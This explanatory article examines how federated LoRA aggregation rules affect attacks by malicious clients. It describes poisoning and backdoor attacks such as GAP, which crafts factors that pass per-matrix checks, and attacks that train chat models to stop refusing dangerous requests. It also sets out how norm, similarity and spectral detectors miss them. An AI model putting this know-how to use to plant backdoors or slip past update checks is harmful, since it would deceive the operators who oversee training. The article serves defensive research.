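# How federated LoRA aggregation schemes shape vulnerability to malicious clients

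## How federated LoRA works and what a malicious client controls

Federated LoRA lets many parties, called clients, fine-tune one shared language model without pooling their data. The clients might be hospitals with patient notes or phones with typed messages. In federated learning, each client trains on its own machine and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes that change small enough to send easily. The server then combines the clients' changes into one, using one of several rules. Because the server never sees the training data, the choice of rule affects what a dishonest client can do to the shared model.

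### One round of federated learning

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard procedure, federated averaging (FedAvg). In each round, the server sends the current model to a random subset of clients. Each one trains the model for a few passes over its own data and returns the result. The server then averages the results, giving a client that holds n_k of the n training examples a weight of n_k/n, and uses the average as the starting model for the next round.

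Averaging two trained networks sometimes fails to produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues found that the average of two digit-recognition networks performed badly if they had been trained from different random starting points, but better than either network if they had shared a starting point. FedAvg therefore gives every client the same model at the start of each round.

### LoRA

A language model consists largely of weight matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) keeps each original matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it. If W is d × k, then A is r × k, B is d × r, and the layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. A maps the input x to r numbers, and B maps those numbers to a change in the output. The product BA is the complete update to W, up to a constant α/r that doesn't affect what follows.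 The rank r limits how many independent directions the update can have. Some papers swap the letters and write the update as AB.

Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the model is initially unchanged. The gradient of each factor contains the other factor as a multiplier, so if both started at zero, neither would ever change, as *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) points out.

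A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, A and B together have only 2 × 16 × 4096 = 131,072, or 0.78% as many.

In the federated version, each client keeps its own copy of W and exchanges only A and B with the server. In the basic round described in *Heterogeneous LoRA for Federated Fine-tuning of On-Device Foundation Models* (2024), the server sends the global B and A to selected clients, which train them on local data and send them back. *ProtegoFed* (2026) calls LoRA the mainstream method for federated instruction tuning, which means teaching a model to follow instructions from examples scattered across clients. Franklin (2026), in *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching*, measured only about 9 megabytes of traffic per client in each direction per round, for a model of 1.1 billion parameters at rank 16.

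### Why the two averages differ

FedAvg was designed to average model parameters directly. With LoRA, the goal is to average the clients' weight updates, each of which is a product BA, but the clients send B and A separately. Multiplying the averaged factors generally doesn't give the average of the products.

Suppose two clients with equal weight in the average each train a rank-1 update to a weight matrix with two inputs and two outputs. Client 1 trains the column B₁ = (1, 0) and the row A₁ = (1, 0). Their product has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so this client strengthens the link from input 1 to output 1. Client 2 trains B₂ = (0, 1) and A₂ = (0, 1), which strengthens the link from input 2 to output 2.

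- Average of the products: the rows are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Each client's link survives at half strength.
- Product of the averages: both averaged factors are (0.5, 0.5), so the rows are (0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25). Each client's link survives at quarter strength, and input 1 now feeds output 2, and input 2 feeds output 1.

Neither client submitted those last two links. They come from the cross terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, in which one client's B meets the other's A. For any two equally weighted clients, subtracting the second average from the first leaves

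¼(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂).

So the gap disappears if all clients have the same value for either factor, and it widens as both factors differ more between clients. This fits *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning*, in which Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) expect the gap to grow when clients train for longer between exchanges or hold very different data.

Researchers disagree about how much this hurts a system whose clients are all honest. *FLoRA* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) calls the cross terms noise and attributes slow training to them. *Convergence Analysis of Aggregation-Broadcast in LoRA-enabled Distributed Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with the product of averages still converges, and that averaging the products and then compressing the result misses the best possible rate because of the compression error. The proof assumes bounded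 gradients and bounded factors, which a malicious client need not satisfy, so it doesn't settle what happens under attack.

### Four aggregation rules

*Towards Building the Federated GPT* (Zhang, Vahidian and colleagues, 2023) introduced FedIT, which uses separate averaging. The server averages all the A matrices and all the B matrices, then uses the product of the two averages, which includes cross terms between different clients' matrices.

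In frozen-factor aggregation, the rule used by FFA-LoRA (Sun et al.), every client keeps the same random A throughout training and sends only B. Averaging the B matrices and then multiplying by A therefore gives the same result as averaging the clients' products BA.

FLoRA, from Wang and colleagues, aggregates updates by stacking. The server places the clients' B matrices side by side and their A matrices one below another, and applies the client weights to one of the two stacks. The product of the stacks is exactly the weighted sum of the clients' complete updates.

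FlexLoRA, from Bai, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models under Heterogeneous Tasks and Client Resources*, uses product averaging. The server multiplies each client's pair of LoRA matrices to get the complete update, averages these updates, and then reduces the average to a low rank with a singular value decomposition (SVD). The SVD splits a matrix into directions ordered by strength, so the server can drop the weak ones.

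Secondary descriptions of these methods are not always reliable. Franklin describes FLoRA as stacking followed by SVD compression, but the original method has no SVD step. The convergence paper classifies FedIT as averaging the products of A and B, although FedIT's clients send A and B and its server averages each matrix separately. These errors matter for security because the aggregation method determines which update reaches the model.

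The four schemes were designed to improve accuracy, reduce communication and protect privacy. FedIT was meant to keep instructions on their owners' devices and reduce the load on weak hardware. FLoRA removes the cross terms and, like FlexLoRA, lets clients train at different ranks. Many later methods also address differing ranks, and *FedRCA* (2026) distinguishes its method from seven earlier ones.

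FFA-LoRA has a subtler motive. Differential privacy protects individual training examples by adding random noise to what a client shares, and with two trained factors the noise multiplies as well:

(B + ξ_B)(A + ξ_A) = BA + ξ_B A + B ξ_A + ξ_B ξ_A.

Sun and colleagues estimate that LoRA has about three times as much noise as full fine-tuning at one realistic privacy setting. Freezing A removes the last two terms and, when the two factors are the same size, halves the number of parameters to train and send. The amplified noise still motivates new designs, such as the one in *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026).

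Freezing A permanently also limits what the adapter can learn. Chen, Guo and colleagues therefore freeze A in one round and B in the next in *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA* (2025). "Robust" in the title refers to small adapters and large numbers of clients, not attackers.

### What a malicious client sees and can change

A malicious client is a participant that sends harmful updates. It knows the current global model because the server broadcasts it, and it can work out the combined change by comparing successive rounds. It does not ordinarily see any other client's individual update. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) makes this its standard assumption.

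Stacking seems to break that assumption. FLoRA's server sends the stacked factors back to the clients, and a stack comes apart again at the boundaries between its blocks. A client that knows the ranks can read off the factors that each of the others sent in that round, though not necessarily whose they were. (This follows from the rule as published; it is not an experimental result.)

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that one participant who knows all the other updates can make a plain weighted average equal any vector it chooses. It subtracts the others' weighted updates from its target and divides the result by its own weight. With ten equal clients, that means sending ten times the target minus the sum of the other nine updates. This update will often be conspicuously large, and an attacker who must guess the other nine, or rely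 on last round's, will miss the target by some margin.

A malicious client can change its training data, its training procedure and the matrices it uploads, but it cannot alter the server's code or other clients' data. It may also be able to overstate how much data it has, which raises its weight under FedAvg, or join several times under false identities, known as sybils. In a small digit-recognition test without LoRA, Fung and colleagues added two sybils to ten honest clients, and the final model classified 96.2% of 1s as 7s.

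The server in this threat model is honest. It has access to every upload but no training data, and it is not told how many clients are malicious. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that the attacker controls fewer than half of the clients, and its experiments include up to 40% malicious clients.

### Poisoned data and altered matrices

A malicious client can produce a harmful update by poisoning its training data or by altering the matrices it sends. If it poisons the data, it adds bad examples to its training set and then trains normally, so the attacker controls the resulting A and B only indirectly. If it alters the matrices, it chooses the numbers in A and B itself and doesn't need to train at all.

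*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the malicious client alters the LoRA matrices A and B directly. The attack searches for an A and a B that each resemble an honest client's but whose product changes the model in a harmful way. Because the attacker must write the matrices itself, a defence that stops poisoned data may do nothing against this attack.

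Poisoned data can enter federated training without a malicious client. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) assumes that all clients are honest but some unknowingly train on contaminated public data. With ten clients and rank-4 adapters on two 7-billion-parameter models, poisoning 10% of the training data made the attack succeed on more than 92% of triggered inputs in every setting. Two checks on client updates, including Krum, kept that rate near zero when most clients had clean data, but failed otherwise.

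### Backdoors and general degradation

Attackers also differ in their goals. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a rare string or an ordinary phrase. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. General degradation needs no trigger and makes the model worse overall. Dong and colleagues mostly report general degradation. For example, BLEU, a score for overlap with reference answers, fell from 0.83 to 0.71 on a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

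A high attack success rate indicates a backdoor only if the rate is much lower on inputs without the trigger. In the FedGraph experiments, Chen and colleagues report both rates for undefended models. One attack on LLaMA2-7B-Chat produced the attacker's negative text on 92% of triggered prompts and 3% of the rest, which is a clear backdoor. Another attack, meant to make the same model comply with harmful requests, succeeded 48% of the time with the trigger and 44% without it, so the trigger had little effect.

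A server can notice general degradation by testing the global model on ordinary questions. A good backdoor passes such a test because the testers don't know the trigger, so the server has to rely mainly on inspecting the updates themselves.

### The server's checks

Four kinds of check recur in the literature on attacks and defences.

- A norm threshold rejects or shrinks any update whose overall size exceeds a limit.
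- A similarity check compares the directions of updates, usually by the cosine of the angle between them; FoolsGold, from Fung and colleagues, gives less weight to clients whose updates keep pointing the same way, on the theory that sybils share a goal and honest clients have varied data.
- A spectral outlier test uses singular values and directions to find the main patterns of variation among the updates, and flags clients that stand out along them.
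- Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, scores each of n updates by its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f is the number of attackers allowed for, and keeps the update with the lowest score.

A common variant, MultiKrum, keeps several updates and averages them. Practitioners preferred it for years before Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) first proved that it was robust, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

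All of these checks take vectors or matrices as input, and with LoRA the server can apply them to A, B or the product BA. In the systems that Dong and colleagues attack, the server checks A and B separately and never checks the product. The checks also require each client's individual update, which the server can't see under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protection that reveals only the sum of the updates.

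Two questions therefore apply to every aggregation rule. The first is which changes to W a malicious client can cause once the server has averaged, stacked or compressed the client's factors with those of the other clients. The second is whether the server, when it decides which updates to accept, has any information that would reveal the attack.

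## The view that averaging A and B separately hides malicious updates

Dong and colleagues argue that separate averaging, the rule in FedIT, leads the server to inspect A and B one at a time, even though only their product affects the model. Their attack, Gradient Assembly Poisoning (GAP), uses factors that look ordinary individually but have a harmful product.

The arithmetic allows this kind of disguise. Take the smallest possible case, in which A and B are single numbers. One honest client sends B = 1 and A = 1, and another sends B = −1 and A = −1. Both products are 1, so these two clients want the same change to the model. A malicious client sends B = 1 and A = −1. A server that compares Bs with Bs and As with As finds nothing odd, because honest clients sent the same numbers. Yet the product is −1, the exact opposite of what the honest clients want. (Real clients should leave an attacker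 much less room than this. FedIT starts them all from the same A and B each round, so honest factors will seldom end up with opposite signs.)

A server that already holds A and B has good practical reason to check them as they arrive instead of first multiplying them into full-size matrices. Dong and colleagues call the weakness this creates "irreducible" and attribute it to every system that handles the factors separately, not just FedIT. In their comparison with eight earlier attacks, GAP is the only attack that alters the factors directly under separate averaging.

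### The four claimed weaknesses

Dong and colleagues divide the problem into four parts:

- Verification gaps: the server checks the size or similarity of A and of B, and no step requires it to look at BA.
- Layer-wise isolation: a client with LoRA in L layers uploads 2L matrices, and the server handles each layer on its own. An attacker can spread a small change over many layers so that no single layer stands out.
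- Bias accumulation: small pushes in one direction add up over many rounds, even if each push stays within the range of honest updates.
- Parameter-behaviour mismatch: normal-looking statistics for A and B are poor evidence of what the model will write once the server has multiplied them.

Only the verification gap depends on LoRA having two factors. An attacker could also spread a change over many layers, or build it up slowly, even if the server averaged complete updates. Every neural network has some mismatch between its parameters and its behaviour. Dong and colleagues link bias accumulation to a fixed low-dimensional subspace, where all updates share the same few directions. In FedIT, however, both factors change every round, so the directions can change too.

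Even the verification gap is about what the server checks, not how it averages. A server could multiply each client's B and A, inspect the product, and still average the factors separately.

FedIT, as Zhang and colleagues published it, does not check A, B or BA. They warn that malicious clients could inject crafted instructions, but leave robust aggregation and outlier detection to future work. An attacker would therefore not need to hide malicious updates from the published version. The server that GAP defeats runs FedIT with added per-matrix checks, which Dong and colleagues assume.

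### What the attack aims at and what limits it

In GAP's offline stage, the attacker fine-tunes its own copy of the model on prompts paired with wrong answers, while trying to preserve the model's performance on ordinary prompts. This produces a harmful adapter, made up of a target A and a target B. In the online stage, during federated training, the attacker uploads matrices that pull the server's average A towards the target A and its average B towards the target B.

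Dong and colleagues set two limits meant to keep each malicious upload inconspicuous. A malicious matrix may not change more between rounds than the client matrix that changes most, and it may not lie further from the mean than the most distant client matrix. The attacker estimates these limits from what the server broadcasts. But the server broadcasts averages, which don't reveal how widely the individual clients' matrices are spread, and they do not explain how the attacker estimates that spread from the averages.

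The limits also slow the attack. Suppose two of ten equally weighted clients are malicious, and both send a matrix at the maximum permitted distance γ from the mean. Together they shift the average by at most 0.2γ from where it would be if they had sent the mean itself. Honest clients then train from the shifted average and may undo part of the shift.

In the efficiency tests, GAP accordingly needed 33 to 42 rounds to reach its target success rate, depending on the model. Ordinary data poisoning needed 54 to 82. Nearly all of GAP's computing cost falls in the offline stage, which took 3.5 GPU-hours for LLaMA-13B, against less than a millionth of a GPU-hour per round afterwards. (The paper's total for that model is 4.20 GPU-hours, which does not follow from those figures.)

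Dong and colleagues write that GAP operates without access to training data. The attacker has no access to other clients' data, but it still needs a harmful dataset of its own for the offline stage.

### The experiments

Dong and colleagues tested GAP on LLaMA at 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, on ChatGLM-6B and on the much smaller GPT-2. They trained the models on Databricks-dolly-15k, a public set of 15,000 instructions with answers, and held out 10% for testing in each training session. Two of the ten clients were malicious and acted independently. The adapters had rank 8 for LLaMA-33B and rank 16 for the other models.

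All ten clients took part in every round, so the two malicious clients always held a fifth of the weight. This helps an attack that has to build up gradually. The FedIT experiment by Zhang and colleagues had 100 clients and picked five at random each round. If 20 were malicious, about a third of the rounds would include no attacker.

The results table compares clean training with training under attack. Perplexity measures how unlikely text is under a language model, so a lower value means more fluent writing. The last column is the share of responses that Dong and colleagues class as explicitly malicious.

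| Model | BLEU, clean → attacked | Perplexity, clean → attacked | Malicious responses, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.80 → 0.71 | 14.92 → 30.42 | 1.43% → 6.55% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.77 → 0.83 | 21.60 → 33.67 | 0.39% → 3.66% |
| LLaMA-33B | 0.81 → 0.81 | 18.01 → 38.02 | 3.13% → 5.13% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 0.76 → 0.57 | 21.32 → 70.09 | 0.32% → 5.60% |
| GPT-2 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 5.85 → 5.17 | 0.00% → 0.67% |

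The last column is the best evidence that GAP has an effect. Malicious responses became more common in all five models, though they never exceeded 7%. Perplexity rose in four models and more than tripled in ChatGLM-6B. BLEU fell in three models, stayed level in LLaMA-33B and rose in LLaMA-13B.

Dong and colleagues attribute LLaMA-33B's steadier scores to its size, reasoning that a larger model has more redundancy to absorb the disturbance. But it was also the only model with rank-8 adapters, and they say a higher rank makes the attack more effective, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of rank.

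### Where the text and the tables disagree

Several figures in the paper's introduction do not match its tables. The introduction reports the fall in LLaMA-13B's BLEU score from 0.83 to 0.71 mentioned earlier, but in the results table that score rises from 0.77 to 0.83. The 0.71 is LLaMA-7B's score under attack, as is the 0.81 that the introduction gives for BERTScore, another accuracy measure.

The abstract reports a BLEU reduction of "up to 14.5%", which matches the drop from 0.83 to 0.71. The figure therefore seems to come from comparing two different models, both under attack. According to the table, BLEU fell by 11% on LLaMA-7B and by 25% on ChatGLM-6B, so the abstract's figure is lower than the largest drop.

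The paper also reports an 833% increase in factual errors on LLaMA-7B, from 0.81% to 7.56% of responses to questions about geography and engineering. An increase of nearly seven percentage points is worrying, but by the same measure more than 92% of the responses were unaffected. The 568% increase on LLaMA-13B, for questions that ask for subjective explanations, is a rise from 0.62% to 4.14%.

The abstract also gives a figure of over 800% for grammatical errors, but the largest rise in the table is 240%, on ChatGLM-6B, where errors went from 3.90 to 13.26 per response. Errors fell on LLaMA-13B.

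Other figures have similar problems:

- The text has ChatGLM-6B's answers of six to ten words becoming 63.1% more common. In the table they become rarer, falling from 4.60% to 2.60% of responses.
- The text puts the share of tested models with significant performance drops at 83.3%, a figure that five models cannot produce.
- The claim that the attack preserves 92.6% of long responses appears to be the average share of long responses in the attacked models, which is 92.5% in the table. It is not the share of the original long responses that survived. In three of the five models, long responses were more common after the attack than before.

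The tables are probably more reliable, but they also contain an odd result. Non-functional responses became rarer in every attacked model, falling from 4.33% to 0.33% in LLaMA-33B. It's hard to see why poisoning would cause this, so the clean and attacked runs may have differed in some other way. Neither table gives the variation between repeated runs, and a change of 0.03 in BLEU could easily be noise.

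Dong and colleagues intend GAP to cause targeted changes in behaviour while leaving ordinary performance intact, and they build the harmful adapter from a set of trigger prompts. But their results tables don't separate prompts with a trigger from prompts without one, so a reader cannot tell a backdoor from general damage. A server that tested the global model on ordinary questions would have a good chance of noticing ChatGLM-6B's jump in perplexity.

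### What the detectors missed

Dong and colleagues ran three detectors against GAP:

| Detector | Malicious clients flagged | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Norm threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FoolsGold | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Spectral signatures | 0.0% | 13.65% |

The norm threshold was almost bound to fail against GAP. It rejects matrices that lie too far from the mean, and GAP keeps its matrices no further from the mean than the most distant honest client's. A threshold that flags no honest clients therefore can't flag GAP, provided the attacker has estimated the distance limits correctly.

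FoolsGold flagged honest clients slightly more often than malicious ones. This may be because it is designed to detect sybils, and the two malicious clients here didn't coordinate.

Spectral signatures, an outlier test, did worse. The test wrongly flagged about one of the eight honest clients per round and caught neither attacker.

Dong and colleagues did not run a well-known attack against the same three detectors as a control. Without that control, a reader can't tell whether GAP is unusually stealthy or the detectors were badly set up. They also did not test Krum, although they cite the paper that introduced it as their source for the norm threshold.

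Two-dimensional maps of the clients' matrices for three layers of ChatGLM-6B at round 30 show the malicious clients mixed in with the honest ones, for both A and B. There is no map of the products of A and B, where the attackers should stand out if the blind-spot argument is right.

### Whether separate averaging is the cause

Even if GAP works as well as the tables suggest, it doesn't follow that separate averaging made it possible. The stated objective is to bring the average A close to the target A and the average B close to the target B. It doesn't include finding two innocent-looking factors with a harmful product. GAP treats A and B as two ordinary lists of numbers and slowly moves each towards a harmful value. An attacker could do the same to a single list in a federated system without LoRA, where there is no product to hide.

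In their feasibility analysis, Dong and colleagues describe a different objective, in which the attacker steers the product of the averages towards the target product, using the cross terms between malicious and honest factors. An attack with this objective would actually exploit the blind spot. The mismatch that produces these cross terms is still a fundamental challenge for federated LoRA, according to *CFLoRA* (2026).

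The optimisation problem written in the paper is different, however. The paper describes it as convex, which roughly means that the attacker can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. This is true when A and B each have their own fixed target, but not in general when the attacker chooses both matrices at once and only their product has a target.

GAP may have evaded detection because the server never checked BA, or because the attacker moved slowly and stayed within the honest range, in which case checking BA might not have helped either. Distinguishing these explanations would require running the same detector on the factors and on the products, at the same false-alarm rate. If the first explanation is right, the detector should catch GAP on the products and miss it on the factors. Testing GAP under another aggregation rule would also help. Dong and colleagues report no detector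 that operates on the products, and all their experiments use separate averaging.

A later attack gives some support to the second explanation. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, present AugMP, which learns the patterns in honest updates and imitates them. They define a client's update as the products BA from all its layers and apply the attacker's distance and similarity limits to those products, not to A and B separately.

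AugMP reduced accuracy at classifying news articles by about 10% on DistilBERT, 26% on Pythia and 5.8% on Qwen2.5, in tests with two malicious clients, five honest ones and 50 rounds. These models are small, with 67 to 500 million parameters. The malicious updates were about as far from the global update as the honest ones were.

If those distances do refer to the products, an attack can blend in among them too, at least by simple measures. However, AugMP's attacker can see some honest clients' individual updates and knows the server's thresholds, which are advantages that GAP does not claim. Cai and colleagues also only plotted the distances and similarities, without running a detector.

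They also disagree with Dong and colleagues about GAP itself, listing it among earlier attacks that typically rely on conspicuous changes, which distance and similarity checks can detect. They didn't run GAP to test this. Dong and colleagues' view is supported by a single set of experiments, and no independent group appears to have published a replication.

### The proposed remedies

Dong and colleagues propose two defences but do not test them. In composition monitoring, the server checks each client's product BA as well as the factors A and B, which sacrifices some of LoRA's efficiency. Adaptive verification applies stricter checks to the layers where small changes do the most harm, such as attention and output layers. The server has to identify those layers and keep adjusting its thresholds as the model changes.

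Composition monitoring is hard to reconcile with the claim that the weakness is irreducible. If it works, a server can keep FedIT's averaging and close the verification gap by inspecting one more matrix per layer. It would help less with the other three weaknesses. A server that checks products one layer at a time can still miss a change spread thinly over many layers or built up over many rounds.

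Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) have since designed a defence along these lines, called HMP-GAE, in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*. The server multiplies each client's B and A and subtracts the current global product. It then compares the result with those of similar clients and with earlier rounds. It gives less weight to clients that fit poorly, then averages the A and B matrices separately with the new weights.

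In a news-sorting test with five honest clients and two malicious ones, HMP-GAE cut both malicious clients' weights to almost zero and kept them there, while all five honest clients kept a positive weight. MultiKrum readmitted malicious clients in some rounds, with a weight of about 0.20. FoolsGold suppressed both attackers but also excluded one honest client for most of the training. The final models differed only slightly. With Qwen2.5, accuracy averaged 88.95% under HMP-GAE and 88.00% under FoolsGold.

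The experiments don't show how much the multiplication step contributes to the defence's performance. In the equations, the defence takes products as input, but in the description of the experiments it takes the "flattened low-rank update" that each client uploads, which could mean the factors. Li and colleagues removed parts of the comparison between clients to measure each part's contribution, but they did not compare products with factors as input or test the defence against GAP.

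## The view that low-rank updates make malicious clients easier to detect

Some researchers think LoRA helps the server more than the attacker. Honest clients' updates differ, and this variation makes malicious updates harder to detect. LoRA updates contain fewer parameters, so they should have less of this variation.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the noise in each entry is independent and has size σ. Its total length is then σ times the square root of the number of entries. That comes to 4096σ for a full 4096 × 4096 matrix and about 362σ for its rank-16 factors, so a malicious change of a given length would stand out about eleven times more. (Real noise isn't independent, and the attacker also has fewer numbers to imitate.)

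Three recent defences look for malicious clients by examining the LoRA factors, A and B. *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Horus, which examines A. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examines changes in B. *INDEXGUARD* (Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris, 2026) pools the entries of both matrices. It only partly supports the view that low-rank updates make detection easier, since it also warns that small adapters allow high-impact manipulation and leave the server with weak evidence.

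General-purpose checks can be unreliable even when the updates are small. Tao and colleagues ran seven of them, including MultiKrum and FoolsGold, on rank-8 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, with three of the ten clients training on harmful answers. In one typical setting, the model handled 91% of dangerous requests safely when all clients were honest and 52% under attack. The best of the seven checks raised the rate under attack to only 62%. The case for easier detection therefore depends on detectors built for LoRA.

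### The shape of A

Horus is a defence for image classifiers whose clients may use different neural networks. Each client attaches LoRA to its first layer and its final classifier, and shares only those LoRA matrices. The server examines the singular values of each client's A matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches its input along each of its independent directions.

It summarises them in two numbers. R is the share of the total that comes from the five largest singular values. At rank 8, the setting in most of the experiments, R is 0.625 if all eight values are equal and approaches 1 as the last three vanish. H, the spectral entropy, is high when the strength is spread evenly and low when a few directions dominate. The score measures how far a client lies from the round's average on each:

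S = λ |(1 − R) − mean(1 − R)| + (1 − λ) |H − mean(H)| / sd(H)

Here λ sets the balance between the two parts. A client can score highly because its A matrix is unusually concentrated or unusually scattered. The server discards clients scoring above a chosen percentile and averages the remaining A and B matrices separately, giving more weight to clients whose strongest direction matches the global one from the previous round.

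Zhang and colleagues chose A after tracking R over many rounds. In the run they plot, R for A in the classifier layer stayed above 90% and was always lower for the two poisoned clients than for the honest one. R for B fluctuated in all three clients and often did not distinguish the poisoned clients from the honest one. Three clients are weak evidence for a general rule, although the paper reports the same pattern for other datasets and attacks.

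The main experiments had ten clients, two of them malicious in each round, and covered three image datasets and six attacks. One attack trains on wrong labels, another, known as LIE, keeps its changes small enough to pass for ordinary variation between clients, and the other four compute a malicious update by optimisation. Horus had the highest accuracy in 49 of 54 combinations of dataset, attack and data split. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it beat the best competing defence by 2.7 percentage points on average.

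Zhang and colleagues also compared detectors that differed only in which matrices they used. Under one of the optimised attacks on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 48.4% with A, 37.6% with B and 39.8% with both. They attribute B's poor result to false alarms, which make the server throw out too many honest clients.

That explanation doesn't fit the published threshold very well. The paper suggests the 95th percentile, and with ten clients at most one can score above it. The server would therefore discard no more than one client per round, whichever matrix it used. B could still do worse by picking the wrong client, but not by removing more of them. Nor could even a perfect score based on A catch both attackers in the same round. (The paper offers 95 as an example, so the experiments may have used another value.)

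It's also unclear how much of Horus's success comes from detection. The paper reports the final models' accuracy but not how many attackers the score caught, and it doesn't include a version of Horus without a detector. Removing the extra weighting for matching directions lowered accuracy under the same attack to 45.4%, below the 47.8% reached by LASA, an earlier defence with no score based on A.

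Horus also did better when clients shared LoRA matrices than when they shared all the parameters of the same two layers. Under the LIE attack, accuracy peaked at rank 16 and was lower at ranks 32 and 64. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the extra room for small malicious changes, but they also say that a high rank makes honest updates harder to combine. Without unattacked runs at each rank, the experiment can't separate the two effects.

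### The direction in which B moves

Safe-FedLLM deals with clients that fine-tune a chat model on harmful answers until it stops refusing dangerous requests, an attack that needs no trigger. Tao and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B with ten clients, three of which took part in each of 100 rounds.

One reason to examine B is that its early changes are a fairly direct, if compressed, record of what the client trained on. If G is the gradient for the whole weight matrix, which depends on the client's data, then the gradient for B is GAᵀ and the gradient for A is BᵀG. Because B normally starts at zero, the first training step leaves A unchanged and changes B by an amount that depends on G and the starting A.

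The server trains its detector before federated training begins. It simulates clients with harmless and harmful data and records how B changes in the first transformer layer. It flattens each set of changes into a vector, scales it to length 1, and fits a logistic regression that uses a weighted sum of the entries to estimate the probability that a client is malicious. Tao and colleagues call this classifier a probe. During federated training, the server treats a client as malicious if this probability is 0.8 or more.

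The probe covers a small part of the adapter. The Llama adapter has 3.41 million parameters, which matches rank-8 LoRA on the query and value matrices of all 32 layers. If that is the layout, the first layer's B matrices hold 40,960 parameters, or 1.2% of the total.

Safe-FedLLM comes in three versions:

- The step-level version applies the probe after each of the client's ten training steps, and sets the client's weight in the average from the share of steps that look harmless.
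- The client-level version applies the probe to the final update and averages the resulting weights over rounds.
- The shadow-level version has each client train a second LoRA adapter, which serves only for inspection and never enters the global model. If a fraction ρ of the shadow's training steps look malicious, the client's weight is multiplied by (1 − ρ)⁷. One suspicious step out of ten cuts the weight by about half, and five cut it to less than 1%.

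On Llama, Tao and colleagues measured detection for four pairs of harmless and harmful datasets, with 20% to 50% of clients malicious:

| Version | Malicious updates flagged | Honest updates flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Step-level | 97.1–100% | 4.8–18.3% |
| Client-level | 100% | 2.5–17.2% |
| Shadow-level | 99.4–100% | 0–0.6% |

These results are much better than those of the general-purpose checks, and the model's responses were also safer. The shadow-level version kept 92% of responses safe in the setting where the best general-purpose check reached 62%. The other two versions were less dependable on Qwen. With one pair of datasets, they reached about 70%, below four of the seven general-purpose checks, while the shadow-level version reached 98%.

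The probe is trained on the same kinds of data that the attackers use, an advantage a real server might lack. Tao and colleagues used separate examples for the probe and the attackers, but the harmful ones came from the same two collections, BeaverTails and MaliciousGen. They don't report training the probe on one collection and testing it on the other. An attacker with a different goal, such as planting a backdoor that leaves ordinary refusals intact, might move B in a direction the probe hasn't learned.

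Tao and colleagues name three more limits. First, the clients must start from the same random numbers as the simulation, because under the gradient formula a different A turns the same G into a different change in B. Second, a probe for one model may work poorly on another. Third, updates drift as the global model changes, so the probe becomes less precise in later rounds. The step-level and client-level versions therefore stop updating clients' weights after round 20.

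### The entries that change most

In IndexGuard, each client identifies which entries of its query and value adapters changed most during local training and sends the server only their positions. The server can then screen clients without labelled examples or the values in A and B, even under secure aggregation, which hides those values.

Clients with the same trigger should change many of the same entries. If two clients each report K positions, their similarity is the number of positions they share divided by K. The server groups similar clients and treats the largest group as honest. It removes a smaller group if its members are unusually similar to one another. This rule can't catch a lone attacker whose positions match no other client's, because a group of one has no internal similarity to measure.

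The standard test had 30 clients, including six malicious ones that each poisoned 5% of their examples. The triggers ranged from a rare word to rewriting the input in biblical style. Dogani and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random malicious client as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUC was between 0.982 and 1.0 across the tasks and triggers.

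Removing the suspected clients also protected the model. IndexGuard kept the attack success rate low, whereas without it the rate rose to about 100% for BERT-base on SST-2, a set of film reviews, and for Llama-2-7B on news articles. However, clean accuracy fell from 0.921 to 0.895 on SST-2 and from 0.690 to 0.651 on the news articles with IndexGuard. Dogani and colleagues attribute this drop to the loss of the removed clients' data. At a poisoning rate of 5%, 95% of a malicious client's data is clean.

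Some labels in the paper's tables are probably wrong. The news-article results are identical, down to the standard deviations, in tables that list 20, 25 and 30 clients, and independent experiments would be very unlikely to match so exactly.

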